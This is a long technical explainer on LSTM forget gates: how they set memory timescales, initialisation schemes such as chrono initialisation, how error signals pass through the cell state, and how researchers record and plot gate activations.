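A network with 1,000 cells reading 100 items has 100,000 retention weights at the last step alone. A timescale reduces each cell to one number, at the price of assuming that its forget gate stays constant. If the cell writes nothing new, its value after n steps is f^n times what it was. The timescale is the n at which this factor reaches 1/e, or about 37 per cent:

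```
f^n = 1/e
n * ln f = -1
n = -1 / ln f
```

When the other terms in the forget gate are zero, f = σ(b_f), so the bias alone determines the timescale, which is 1/ln(1 + e^(-b_f)).

| Forget bias | Forget gate | Timescale in steps | Left after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.731 | 3.2 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.953 | 20.6 | 62% |
| 4.6 | 0.990 | 100 | 90% |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 993 | 99% |

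Raising the forget gate from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the memory ten times as long, though the change is barely visible on a plot with an axis from 0 to 1.

Some papers use 1/(1 - f) instead. *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) gives 3.7 steps for a bias of 1, while the formula above gives 3.2. The two formulas differ by about half a step however long the memory is, so the choice matters only for very short memories.

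### Setting the timescale before training

Staudemeyer and Rothstein Morris explain that the bias usually starts positive so that a cell does not forget before it has learned anything. A bias of 1 became the common default, but the table shows that it gives little protection. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Forget Gate*, illustrate the problem with a network that reads images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time. These images contain many runs of 10 to 20 blank pixels. With a bias of 1, a cell has at most 4.4 per cent of its contents left after a run of 10.

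Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, derived a better starting point from an argument about speed. A plain recurrent network that handles a sequence well may fail when the same sequence is slowed fourfold, so that each character appears four times in a row. They asked what a network would need to be unaffected by such changes.

Their derivation treats time as continuous. A plain recurrent network then has a hidden state that moves towards a new value at a fixed rate. Slowing the input by a constant factor requires the state to move more slowly by the same factor, and translating this back into separate steps gives

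```
h_t = r * tanh(...) + (1 - r) * h_(t-1)
```

Here r is a rate between 0 and 1 that the network can learn, and 1/r is roughly the network's forgetting time. If the input speeds up and slows down, one fixed rate is not enough, so the network has to compute a new r_t at each step from what it has read. This r_t acts as an input gate, and 1 - r_t as the matching forget gate. This derivation gives tied gates without mentioning gradients, but it gives no reason for an output gate.

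Tallec and Ollivier tested this with a task in which a network had to output the previous character of a random string. They stretched the strings by repeating characters. Plain recurrent networks did badly unless the stretching was mild. Networks with one constant, learned rate per unit performed perfectly when every character was repeated the same number of times, but not when the number varied. Gated networks performed perfectly in both cases.

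If 1/r is a forgetting time, then someone who knows roughly how far back a task reaches can choose the starting biases to match. Tallec and Ollivier's method, chrono initialisation, draws a random number u for each cell, evenly between 1 and T_max - 1, where T_max is the longest expected delay. It then sets

```
b_f = ln u
b_i = -ln u
```

This makes the forget gate start near u/(1 + u) and the input gate near 1/(1 + u). A cell with u = 99 starts with a forget gate of 0.99, an input gate of 0.01 and a timescale of about 100 steps. It begins as a slow running average, taking in 1 per cent of each new candidate. For the digit images, which have 784 pixels, the slowest cells keep about 97 per cent of their contents across 20 blank pixels. Training can change all these biases.

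In Tallec and Ollivier's experiments, chrono initialisation helped more on tasks that needed longer memory. On the adding problem, where the network must add two marked numbers from a long list, LSTMs with chrono initialisation learned about seven times faster than those with a bias of 1 when the list had 750 entries. They also did far better on a task that required repeating ten characters after a fixed delay of 500 or 2,000 steps. The two initialisations scored almost the same, 1.37 and 1.38, on predicting the next character of Wikipedia text, and a different gated network showed no clear change on Penn Treebank word prediction. Tallec and Ollivier guessed that short-range dependencies dominate in text.

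In October 2026, Kholodniak and Prokhorov published a much larger comparison, *Gate Initialisation versus Recurrent Dropout and Zoneout in Learning Long Dependencies*. They trained 720 small LSTMs and GRUs on the adding problem and on recalling a symbol from the first step. All 360 networks with chrono initialisation learned their task within 5,000 updates, compared with 120 of the 360 with conventional biases.

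Many of the networks that failed were learning slowly. None of the 35 conventional LSTMs trained on adding problems of length 200 succeeded in 5,000 updates, but all 35 did within 20,000. The contrast is also partly due to the design, because Kholodniak and Prokhorov chose sequence lengths that conventional networks would find hard. Rerunning the networks without added noise, using the standard PyTorch software, gave a similar result, 60 of 60 against 27 of 60.

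T_max doesn't have to be accurate on these tasks. When it was about four times too small or too large, 119 of 120 networks still learned. With the smaller value, even the slowest possible cell would have kept only 1 or 2 per cent of its contents over the whole sequence at the start of training, so a weak trace of the early input was apparently enough for the networks to learn from. Kholodniak and Prokhorov did not test a single high bias shared by all cells, so it is unclear whether the spread of timescales helps or whether any long timescale is enough.

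*Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* proposes drawing each cell's starting forget gate value uniformly between 0 and 1, which doesn't require a T_max. About one cell in ten then has a timescale above 10 steps, and one in a hundred has a timescale above 100. By contrast, chrono initialisation for 784 steps gives only about one cell in a hundred a timescale below 10.

### Timescales in a trained language model

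Starting values are a poor guide to the values a network has after training. In *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020) trained a network with three layers and 2,700 cells on the Penn Treebank. They then estimated each cell's timescale by averaging its forget gate over test text and using that average as f in -1/ln f. Over 90 per cent of the timescales were below 10 steps, and the longest were around 150.

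The average doesn't show whether a cell forgets gradually or all at once. A cell whose forget gate is 1 for nine steps and 0 on the tenth has a mean of 0.9 and an estimated timescale of 9.5 steps, the same as a cell with a constant 0.9. But after nine steps the first cell still holds all of its input, while the second has lost 61 per cent. Retention depends on the product of the gate values, so averaging ln f would describe the typical decay more accurately. The ordinary mean gives a timescale at least as long as that method would, so this error can't explain why so many of the estimates were short.

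Mahto and colleagues had a prediction for the whole distribution of timescales. In natural language, the statistical connection between two words weakens with distance t roughly as a power law, t^(-d). A single cell with a constant forget gate decays exponentially, which is much faster in the long run. A mixture of cells can come close to a power law, though, if their timescales T follow an Inverse Gamma distribution, which has many short timescales and a long, thin tail of large ones:

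```
P(T) = T^(-d-1) * e^(-1/T) / Γ(d)
average of e^(-t/T) over P(T) = (t + 1)^(-d)
```

The constant Γ(d) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With d = 0.56, this mixture keeps about 7.5 per cent of a value after 100 steps, whereas a single cell with a timescale of 10 keeps less than 0.005 per cent.

The trained network's timescales fitted this kind of distribution. As a control, Mahto and colleagues trained the same network on artificial text in which each word depended only on the one before. The resulting timescales formed a narrow peak at about half a step. This shows that the estimated timescales depend on how much memory the text requires.

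Work on a different task supports the idea of mixing. Livi (2025), in *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained five kinds of network to combine inputs from 64 to 768 steps back, and measured how the influence of past steps on the training updates faded with distance. The influence faded exponentially, by 5 to 7 per cent per step, in two networks whose units had almost identical timescales. It followed something close to a power law in a GRU and in a simpler network with a separate gate for each unit. The LSTM fell in between, with a decay of about 0.4 per cent per step, or a timescale of roughly 250 steps. Its forget gates had started near 0.5, a timescale of 1.4 steps, so extended training on a task that needs memory can overcome a short initial timescale.

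### Assigning timescales through the bias

Mahto and colleagues then fixed the timescales in advance. Solving the timescale formula for the bias gives

```
b_f = -ln(e^(1/T) - 1)
```

They set b_i = -b_f and, unlike Tallec and Ollivier, kept both biases fixed during training. Half the cells in the first layer had a timescale of 3 steps and half had 4. The second layer's timescales came from an Inverse Gamma distribution, with 80 per cent below 20 steps and the rest ranging up to thousands of steps. They trained the third layer as usual.

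The weights on the input and hidden state could still raise or lower the forget gates' values, so a fixed bias did not guarantee a fixed timescale. Even so, the timescales estimated after training correlated strongly with the assigned ones, and changing an input word had a longer-lasting effect on cells with longer assigned timescales.

Perplexity fell from 61.4 to 59.7 on the Penn Treebank and from 69.9 to 68.1 on WikiText-2, a larger collection of Wikipedia text. Most of the improvement was on rare words. For Penn Treebank words that occurred fewer than 100 times in training, perplexity fell from about 2,250 to 2,100, while for words with more than 10,000 occurrences it stayed at 6.8. The improvement held across five training runs.

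It is less clear whether the particular distribution caused the improvement. The best-performing value of d was 0.56, but the timescales the ordinary network learned in training fitted a value of 1.4, which implies fewer long-lived cells. The comparison was also with a standard LSTM, so other ways of supplying long-lived cells might have worked equally well.

Mahto and colleagues also tried strings with two kinds of nested bracket, the task on which Suzgun and colleagues' LSTMs had failed almost completely at longer lengths. This time the training and test strings covered the same range of lengths, up to 200 symbols. The ordinary LSTM got 91.7 per cent of strings entirely right, and the LSTM with assigned timescales got 93.8 per cent. The gain came from strings in which at least one opening bracket was more than 75 steps from its match.

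To find out what the different timescales were for, the researchers sorted the second layer's cells by assigned timescale and silenced them 50 at a time. Predictions of rare words worsened most when the silenced cells had timescales of 20 to 300 steps, and predictions of the most common words worsened most when the timescales were under one step. These results are better evidence than the gate averages alone because they connect timescale to the network's output. However, they cover groups of cells and broad classes of words, so they do not show what any single cell stores.

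### Changing the timescale of a trained network

A physical system with a known response time allows a more direct check of what a timescale means. The moisture in a dead twig or log follows the weather with a delay that depends on its thickness, and wildfire forecasters classify fuels by delays of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 hours. In the simplest model, the moisture after each hour is a weighted average of its old value and the value the current weather would eventually produce. The weight on the old value is e^(-1/T), where T is the delay in hours, which gives 0.37, 0.905, 0.99 and 0.999 for the four classes.

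This has the same form as an LSTM cell with constant gates and i = 1 - f. Hirschi (2026) proved in *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* that an LSTM can approximate any such system as closely as desired, and that adjusting specific parameters then changes the system's speed. In the idealised cell, changing from a 10-hour to a 100-hour fuel requires raising the forget bias from 2.25 to 4.60 and lowering the input bias by the same amount.

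Hirschi applied the idea to a network trained on plentiful measurements of 10-hour fuels, altering it to predict the other three classes, for which data are scarce. The altered network was about as accurate as networks adapted by standard retraining methods, although Hirschi changed only a small fraction of the parameters those methods change. The proof doesn't guarantee this result, because a trained LSTM has gates that vary with the weather and cells that influence one another.

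## Following the error signal back through the cell

The forget gates that set a cell's timescale also affect whether training can produce a long memory. Suppose a network gets the last symbol of a sequence wrong because it did not store the first one. To correct this, training needs an error signal at the first step, meaning the derivative of the network's error with respect to an internal value at that step. The usual explanation of why LSTMs can learn long dependencies is that this derivative stays large enough as it passes back through the cell state.

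### Why the signal vanishes or explodes

The simplest case is a single unit connected to itself with weight w:

```
net_t = w * y_(t-1) + input_t
y_t   = f(net_t)
```

By the chain rule, a small change in y_(t-1) changes y_t by f'(net_t) * w times as much, where f' is the slope of f. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the corresponding factor at each step back, so it applies q such factors over q steps.

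The logistic function's slope is f(1 - f), which peaks at 0.25 when f is 0.5. With a weight of 1, ten steps back therefore leave less than a millionth of the error signal (at most 0.25^10). If the weight is between -4 and 4, each step multiplies the signal by a factor smaller than 1 in size, so the signal shrinks exponentially.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber explained why a weight above 4 usually doesn't solve the problem. A large weight also pushes net_t away from zero, and the slope there falls faster than the weight grows. If the unit's previous value is 1 and it has no other input, the factor peaks at 0.22 when the weight is about 1.5, and drops to 0.0005 when the weight is 10.

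The error signal explodes only if the weight is large and net_t stays near zero. A unit with w = 8 and a constant input of -4 can rest at 0.5, where the factor is 0.25 * 8 = 2. Ten steps then multiply the error signal by 1,024, and the resulting large updates can make the weights oscillate.

In a network with many units, the signal follows every route through them, and each factor becomes a matrix. The norm of the recurrent weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) showed that long-range signals must vanish if this norm is below 4 for logistic units or below 1 for tanh units. Above those limits, the signals may or may not explode.

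Pascanu and his co-authors dealt with exploding gradients by gradient clipping. When the gradient is longer than some threshold, the training program shortens it but keeps its direction. Neither clipping nor a higher learning rate can bring back a signal that has vanished. The update to each shared weight adds up contributions from all steps, and a higher learning rate scales them all equally, so the recent ones still dominate.

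### Deriving the constant error carousel

For the error signal to pass back through the unit unchanged, every factor has to equal 1:

```
f'(net) * w = 1     for every value of net
```

The slope of f is then 1/w everywhere, so f is a straight line, f(net) = net/w, apart from a possible added constant. With no other input, the unit's next value is f(w * y_(t-1)) = y_(t-1). The condition for a constant error signal therefore also keeps the stored value constant. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber took the simplest solution, w = 1 and f(net) = net, as their constant error carousel.

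The gates they added to resolve the input and output weight conflicts complicate this result. In the 1997 cell, c_t = c_(t-1) + i_t * g_t, and both i_t and g_t depend on the previous hidden state, which depends on c_(t-1). The derivative has three terms:

```
dc_t/dc_(t-1) = 1  +  g_t * di_t/dc_(t-1)  +  i_t * dg_t/dc_(t-1)
```

The carousel accounts only for the term equal to 1. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber set the other two terms to zero in their training algorithm. When an error signal reached the input of a gate or a candidate, the algorithm used it to change the incoming weights and then discarded it. In *Cells in Multidimensional Recurrent Neural Networks*, Leifert, Strauß and colleagues (2014) confirm by calculation that this truncated derivative is exactly 1 over any number of steps.

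With truncation, the cell rescales an error signal only where the signal enters and where it leaves. When the signal enters, the cell multiplies it by the output gate and the slope of the tanh at the current state. When the signal leaves for the candidate's weights, the cell multiplies it by the input gate and the slope of the candidate's own tanh. If both gates are 0.5, the state is 1 and the candidate was near 0, the two factors are 0.21 and 0.5, so about a tenth of the signal gets through, whether the cell stored the candidate 10 steps ago or 1,000.

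The 1997 guarantee of constant error flow applies only to this truncated gradient, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber stated. They recommended truncation partly because it needed less computation. In a few experiments with the full gradient they found no significant difference, which they attributed to the error vanishing quickly outside the carousels. Leifert and colleagues also assumed truncation in their proofs, but for handwriting recognition they trained with the full gradient because it worked much better. Standard software now computes the full gradient by default, so the 1997 proof does not directly cover most LSTMs in use.

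### What the 1997 experiments tested

The two 100-symbol sequences that differed only at their ends gave the clearest comparison with older methods. Real-time recurrent learning, which calculates the same gradient as backpropagation through time but carries the derivatives forwards, solved up to 78 per cent of trials with a delay of 4 steps and none with a delay of 10. At a delay of 100, the LSTM always succeeded, but neither real-time recurrent learning nor backpropagation through time solved any trials within 5 million training sequences.

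A third competitor, the neural sequence chunker, did solve one in three trials at this delay. This pair of networks compresses predictable stretches of a sequence, and it failed once the middle symbols were random.

In the harder task, each sequence had an x or a y near the start, followed by a long run of random distractor symbols. A trigger symbol then marked when the network had to output the x or y. The network received an error signal only at the end. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber ran 20 trials for each setting.

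| Minimum delay, roughly | Different distractor symbols | Mean training sequences needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 31,000 |
| 500 | 500 | 38,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 49,000 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 203,000 |

Making the delay 20 times as long increased training time by only about 60 per cent, provided the number of distractor symbols grew with it. With only 50 distractor symbols at the longer delay, each appeared about 20 times per sequence and training took four times as long, so frequent distractors slowed training more than distance did. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber gave no scores for the older methods here because these had already failed at 10 steps.

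Apart from the Reber grammar, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber chose tasks with no short training examples from which a network could generalise to long ones. They also found that some earlier benchmarks for long memory were too easy. Drawing random weights until a network worked solved one of them faster than the LSTM did.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also acknowledged a type of problem that the truncated LSTM would not easily solve. In a delayed XOR task, the label depends on whether two widely separated inputs are the same or different. Storing only one of the inputs does not reduce the expected error, so training can't reduce the error gradually by first solving an easier part of the task.

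### The forget gate and the direct path

Adding a forget gate replaces the 1 in the derivative with f_t. Along the direct path, which stays in the cell state throughout, the error signal from step t back to step j shrinks by

```
f_t * f_(t-1) * ... * f_(j+1)
```

This product of forget gates is the retention weight without its input gate, so the error signal fades at the same rate as a stored value. After 100 steps, about 37% of the signal remains if every forget gate is 0.99, and about 0.003% if every gate is 0.9. Because a forget gate can't exceed 1, the signal can vanish along the direct path but can't explode.

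Recent accounts often explain LSTMs using this path alone. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the gradient passes through many time steps without decaying if the forget gate is close to 1. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes the forget gate values as dominating the diagonal of the cell state's derivative matrix. Both descriptions are accurate when the other paths contribute little.

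### The indirect paths

In the full derivative, a change in the cell state also changes the hidden state, which affects every gate and candidate at the next step. Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues (2018), in *h-detach*, wrote out all the terms. In the notation used here, with δ for a small change, they are

```
δc_t = f_t * δc_(t-1)  +  P_t δh_(t-1)
δh_t = [o_t (1 - tanh²(c_t))] * δc_t  +  Q_t δh_(t-1)

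P_t =  [c_(t-1) f_t (1 - f_t)] W_fh      through the forget gate
     + [g_t i_t (1 - i_t)] W_ih          through the input gate
     + [i_t (1 - g_t²)] W_gh             through the candidate

Q_t =  [tanh(c_t) o_t (1 - o_t)] W_oh    through the output gate
```

Each square bracket before a matrix holds one number per cell, which multiplies that cell's row of the matrix. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the same factors in reverse order. Over 100 steps, there is one direct path for each cell and an enormous number of indirect paths, which leave the cell state at some steps and return at others.

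The equations also show when the indirect paths disappear. A saturated gate removes its own term, because f(1 - f) is close to 0 when the gate's value is near 0 or 1. A closed input gate removes both its own term and the candidate's. A closed output gate keeps changes in the cell state from reaching the hidden state. In the hand-built counter, all the gates are open and saturated, and no recurrent weights feed the gates or the candidate, so only the direct path remains.

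In other cells, the indirect paths can matter far more than the forget gate. For example, in a single cell resting at zero with f = 0.99, i = o = 0.5 and no input, three of the four indirect terms are zero, and the candidate's term adds 0.25 * W_gh to the factor for each step.

| Candidate's recurrent weight | Factor per step | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | 0.74 | 0.00000000000008 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
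| 1 | 1.24 | 2,200,000,000 |

The direct path contributes 0.37 in every row. With a weight of -1, the indirect paths cancel it almost completely, and with a weight of 1, they are much larger than it. A plot of the forget gate would look the same in all three cases. The growth in the last row can't continue in a running cell, because the tanh flattens and the factor falls once the state moves well away from zero.

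Starting biases change this a lot. With chrono initialisation for a cell with a timescale of about 100 steps, the input gate starts at 0.01 instead of 0.5, and the results for weights of -1 and 1 become 0.22 and 0.61. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby similarly conclude that, in the whole network, these biases let hardly any signal through the indirect routes (the forget gate, input gate and candidate) at the start of training. The output gate's route stays open because chrono initialisation does not push that gate towards either extreme.

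Trained networks may be more orderly than the example suggests. Livi's *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) approximates the full derivative by the product of the gates plus first-order corrections for paths that leave the direct route once. In the networks studied, the total influence calculated this way faded with distance in almost the same pattern as the exact total, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. Livi interprets the result as a separate learning rate for each unit, which depends on the gates' values over time.

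A gradient can also be large enough to compute accurately but too weak to learn from, because training estimates it from a limited number of noisy examples. In Livi's theory, the data needed to detect a dependency grow as a power of 1 divided by the signal's strength, and for Gaussian noise that power is 2. If the signal falls by 1 per cent per step, every extra 69 steps halve it and quadruple the number of training sequences needed. Noise with more extreme values raises the power. Adding data therefore only slowly increases the length of the dependencies a network can learn, and slowing the signal's decay is much more effective.

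### Blocking the indirect paths during training

Kanuparthi and colleagues argued that large recurrent weights make the indirect paths far outweigh the direct one. The direct terms are limited because gates can't exceed 1 and a cell state can grow by at most 1 per step. The indirect terms are proportional to the recurrent weights, so multiplying them over many steps raises those weights to high powers.

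The h-detach method randomly blocks the error signal from passing back through the previous hidden state into the gates and candidates. It affects only the gradient, leaving the network's outputs unchanged. Blocking at every step would reproduce the 1997 truncation. With a blocking probability of 0.25, a path that passes through the hidden state k times keeps on average 0.75^k of its strength, so the signal loses a quarter of its strength after one pass and almost all of it after 100.

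The h-detach paper tests the method on a copying task, in which an LSTM with 128 cells reads ten symbols and must repeat them after a delay. At a delay of 100 steps, most ordinary LSTMs reached about 100 per cent accuracy, and h-detach only made learning faster. At a delay of 300, the best ordinary LSTM reached about 82 per cent and several did much worse. With h-detach, accuracy reached 100 per cent and depended less on the random starting weights.

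The networks trained at a delay of 100 also coped better with longer delays:

| Delay in the test | Ordinary LSTM | Blocking probability 0.25 | Blocking probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 65% | 91% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 63% | 44% |
| 5,000 | 15% | 42% | 25% |

Blocking half the time was worse than blocking a quarter of the time at every delay. This suggests that the indirect paths also carry something useful, which fits Leifert and colleagues' preference for the full gradient.

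As a control, Kanuparthi and colleagues blocked the cell-state path instead. On the copying task with a delay of 100, the network had not learned the task after 500 passes through the training data, while most ordinary LSTMs needed about 150. On handwritten digits read pixel by pixel, no run got above 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.5 per cent for an ordinary LSTM. This is good evidence that learning these tasks depends on the cell-state path.

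The evidence for swamping is less direct, because these experiments compare accuracy and not the sizes of the two parts of the gradient. Training without gradient clipping gave some further support, since an ordinary LSTM became extremely unstable on the digits while one trained with h-detach stayed stable. The benefit of h-detach depended on the task. It raised accuracy on the digits from 91.1 to 92.3 per cent when the pixels were in a fixed random order, but made no difference when they were in their normal order. Kanuparthi and colleagues noticed no benefit in language modelling.

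### The gates have to be learned too

An open forget gate protects the error signal, but an untrained network has to learn when to open it. Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026), in *The RNN Homunculus*, argue that the standard explanation skips this step. Their title refers to explanations that account for a difficult ability by assuming a smaller agent inside with the same ability. For the forget gate at step t, the learning signal is

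```
dE/df_t = dE/dc_t * c_(t-1)
```

where E is the network's error. The first factor is the error signal at the cell state, which has to pass back through all the later steps. If the later forget gates are half closed, little of it arrives, so the gate at step t gets almost no signal for learning to stay open. Passing the signal on to the gate's weights multiplies it by f_t(1 - f_t) as well, which is at most 0.25.

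Fan and colleagues tested this with a version of the XOR task that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had expected to be difficult. Each sequence contains two informative symbols among random fillers. Both informative symbols come from the same pair, either 0 and 1 or 2 and 3. The label depends on which pair they come from and whether they are equal, so there are four labels and random guessing is right 25 per cent of the time. In a long example, the informative symbols are at the two ends of the sequence. A network that has forgotten the first can still identify the pair from the last, and guessing between the two remaining labels gives 50 per cent accuracy.

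They trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten hidden units on 1,000 examples of each label, with 25 runs per setting. When every training example was long, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent as the sequences got longer. The networks had learned to use the last symbol but not to remember the first.

The researchers then replaced 20 per cent of the training examples with "short" ones, which had the same total length but had both informative symbols among the last ten positions. Mean accuracy on long test examples was now about 90 per cent or higher at every length. Plain recurrent networks stayed near 50 per cent on long sequences, even with 24 units.

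Some of what the gates learned also transferred between the two pairs. When only the pair 2 and 3 had short examples, accuracy on that pair was above 90 per cent, and accuracy on the other pair rose to about 70 to 85 per cent on longer sequences. Fan and colleagues suggest that both pairs need the same skill of preserving the state through filler symbols, but each also needs its own rule for what to store.

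The position of the informative symbols in the short examples also mattered. In sequences of 100 symbols, results were worse when both informative symbols were very close to the end, probably because there was too little filler for the network to learn to ignore it. Results were also worse when the range of positions was very wide, because this made the supposedly short examples long again.

The researchers compared the error signal in two GRU runs on a two-label version with 100 symbols. The largest gradient they recorded at the early positions was around 10^-12 with only long examples, and between 10^-4 and 10^-3 with 40 per cent short examples. In the run with short examples, accuracy on long examples stayed near chance for more than 50 passes through the data and then rose quickly to 100 per cent. This pattern fits their account, in which the gates learn from the short examples and then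 let the signal through on the long ones. But a successful network may have large gradients for other reasons, and the comparison covers only one run of each kind.

In two simplified networks, minGRU and minLSTM, the gates and candidates depend only on the current input. These networks therefore have no indirect paths, and the derivative is exactly the product of the gates that keep the old state. Their accuracy also fell towards chance when all the examples were long, which half-closed gates can explain but swamping by indirect paths can't. When 40 per cent of the examples were short, every run reached 100 per cent accuracy at every length.

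The failure may depend heavily on the gates' initial values. Fan and colleagues initialised their LSTMs with forget gates near 0.5, which leaves less than 10^-30 of an error signal on the direct path after 100 steps. A large positive forget-gate bias would have opened that path from the start of training. Kholodniak and Prokhorov's networks with chrono initialisation all learned long adding and recall tasks without such help, but in those tasks remembering one item is useful by itself. Nobody has yet shown whether a better starting bias would be enough for LSTMs to learn Fan and colleagues' XOR task.

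Mamba and an xLSTM did much better than the ordinary LSTM on long examples alone, with mean accuracy above 80 per cent at every length. Fan and colleagues could not explain the difference. Starting timescales are one possible explanation, since their Mamba settings probably made its state decay slowly from the start. The small training set may also have contributed to the failures. In the unsuccessful GRU run, accuracy rose to about 70 per cent on the training examples but stayed at chance on new ones, so the network was partly memorising the training examples.

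This is consistent with the 1997 results, in which LSTMs bridged 1,000 steps without training on any short examples. Those LSTMs had no forget gate, so the direct path had a factor of 1 from the start of training. The tasks also allowed partial progress. In one, the network had to report the order of two widely separated symbols, each an X or a Y, with a separate label for each of the four combinations. Remembering either symbol cut the possible labels from four to two. In the XOR task, by contrast, remembering the first symbol is useless until the network also learns to compare it with the second.

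### Why a surviving gradient does not show a readable memory

Mathematically, if the forget gates stay close to 1 between two steps, the direct part of the derivative between those steps also stays close to 1, whatever the cell contains. For example, a cell with its forget gate at 1 and its input gate at 0 throughout holds zero for the whole sequence, so it stores nothing even though its direct derivative is exactly 1.

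A cell can also store a value and then obscure it with later additions. Suppose it stores either +1 or -1, then keeps its forget and input gates at 1 while 100 random candidates of +1 or -1 arrive. The derivative of the final state with respect to the first value is still 1, but the random additions typically move the state by about 10 in either direction, so the best guess at the first value from the final state is right only 54 per cent of the time. For this reason, Fan and colleagues did not rely on forget gates alone when they examined a successful LSTM. Its forget gates rose on filler symbols, but whether the state was preserved also depended on the input gate and the candidate. They measured how much the hidden state changed at each step and found smaller changes at filler symbols than at informative ones.

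Conversely, a cell can have a clear memory and almost no gradient. At each quotation mark, the hand-built switch multiplies a small change in its state by less than a millionth, yet replacing a state of 0 with 1 just before the mark reverses the result. Pascanu and colleagues connect vanishing gradients with attractors, states to which a network returns after a small disturbance. The error correction that makes the switch more reliable than a counter also makes its derivative vanish, so gradient descent has very little signal for finding such a memory.

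## Recording and plotting gate activations

Language models trained by gradient descent contain cells that behave much like the hand-built quotation switch, even though that switch gives gradient descent almost no signal. Researchers found these cells by running trained networks on ordinary text, then recording and plotting the values inside each cell.

### What to save, and on which inputs

Six values are worth saving for every cell at every step: the three gates, the candidate, the cell state and the hidden state. Most software doesn't return them all. PyTorch's LSTM layer returns the top layer's hidden state at every step, the cell state only at the end, and no gate values. People usually recover the missing values by calculating the six LSTM equations one step at a time with the trained weights. PyTorch stacks these weights in the order input gate, forget gate, candidate, output gate,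 so it is easy to swap two by accident. Comparing the recalculated hidden states with the ones the software returns will reveal the mistake.

One 180-day run of the 1,024-cell streamflow model produces 1,105,920 recorded numbers, or about 4.4 megabytes, so 10,000 runs would take 44 gigabytes. It is more practical to keep full records for a few sequences and only counts and averages for the rest.

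The inputs should be data that the network did not see in training, and any random noise used in training should be turned off. Each step also needs labels, such as the current character, its position and whether it is inside quotation marks. The cell state normally starts at zero, so the first steps of each sequence may look unusual and are best analysed separately.

It also helps to record the same network before training. *ReGLA* (2025) compares gate activations before and after training in a language model with a newer kind of forget gate. When the ordinary gates started at extreme values, training barely changed them. A plot of the trained gates alone would have seemed to show something about language, even though the values mostly reflected the starting biases.

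### Three plots

A trace shows the values of one cell over one sequence. *CNNs, LSTMs, and Attention Networks for Pathology Detection in Medical Data* (2019) includes a trace from a two-unit LSTM that classifies heart recordings. Over five seconds, the forget and output gates stayed high while the input gate and candidate varied. The cells were therefore keeping most of their contents, and any large change had to come from newly written values. A trace is good for checking an idea about one cell, but it can't show how common the behaviour is.

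A saturation plot covers a whole layer and a large amount of data. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, counted how often each gate was above 0.9 and how often it was below 0.1. Each gate becomes a dot, with the first fraction on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. The fractions can't add up to more than 1, so all the dots lie in a triangle. The hand-built cells, with the switch reading `a"bc"d`, would appear at these positions:

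| Gate | Fraction above 0.9 | Fraction below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, forget gate | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Switch, input gate | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Switch, output gate | 1 | 0 |
| Counter, all three gates | 1 | 0 |
| Any gate that stays at 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Dots on the sloping edge of the triangle represent gates that are always saturated, and dots near the origin represent gates that rarely are. If a forget gate near the origin never exceeds 0.9, it leaves at most 12 per cent of a stored value after 20 steps, so its cell can't hold anything for long by itself.

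The third plot shows the mean value of a gate for each type of input. The switch's forget gate averages 0 at quotation marks and 1 at all other characters, which shows that the marks are the inputs that affect it. Its input gate averages 0.5 at the marks, because it is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at the closing one. Plotting separate averages for opening and closing marks shows this difference.

### Why it makes sense to look at single cells

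In some neural networks, the individual numbers in a layer are arbitrary. If a layer passes its numbers on through purely linear connections, someone could rotate them, replacing each with a fixed mixture of all of them, and reverse the rotation in the next layer's weights without changing the outputs. Each number would then represent something different.

The LSTM's coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication prevents this. Suppose two cells hold (1, 0) and their forget gates are also (1, 0). The first cell keeps its value and the second is cleared, so the state stays (1, 0). Rotating the original state by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Applying the same gates then gives (0.71, 0), and rotating back gives (0.5, -0.5) instead of (1, 0).

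Choosing new gate values for the rotated cells doesn't help. Keeping whatever was in the first cell would require both new gates to be 1, and clearing whatever was in the second would require both to be 0. In general, a matrix Q that mixes the cells would have to satisfy

```
Q (f * c) = f' * (Q c)     for every c
```

where f' is the list of gate values in the new coordinates. When the forget gates of different cells can take different values, this is possible only if each new coordinate is a multiple of one old cell. The tanh in h_t = o_t * tanh(c_t) then rules out any change of scale, because tanh(2c) is not a constant multiple of tanh(c).

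The cells can still be reordered, and their signs reversed, without changing the network's outputs. Reversing a cell's sign means negating the weights and bias of its candidate, then negating every weight applied to its hidden value. All the gates keep their values. If a cell that tracks quotations is number 37 and holds -1 inside them, both the number and the sign are therefore arbitrary.

This argument depends on each cell having its own gates. *M$^2$RNN* (2026) describes a language model with one forget gate per head, a separate block of the memory. Multiplying a whole block by one number has the same effect before and after a rotation, so this gate is no reason to read the coordinates within the block individually. Giving each head a list of forget gate values improved results only marginally.

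### Fixed axes do not give each cell one meaning

The cells are well-defined parts of the LSTM, but training does not require each one to store a single fact. Suppose a network must remember whether a colon or a dash, or both, have occurred in a text where each appears at most once. It could use one cell for each mark. It could equally add 1 to both cells at the colon, and at the dash add 1 to the first cell and subtract 1 from the second.

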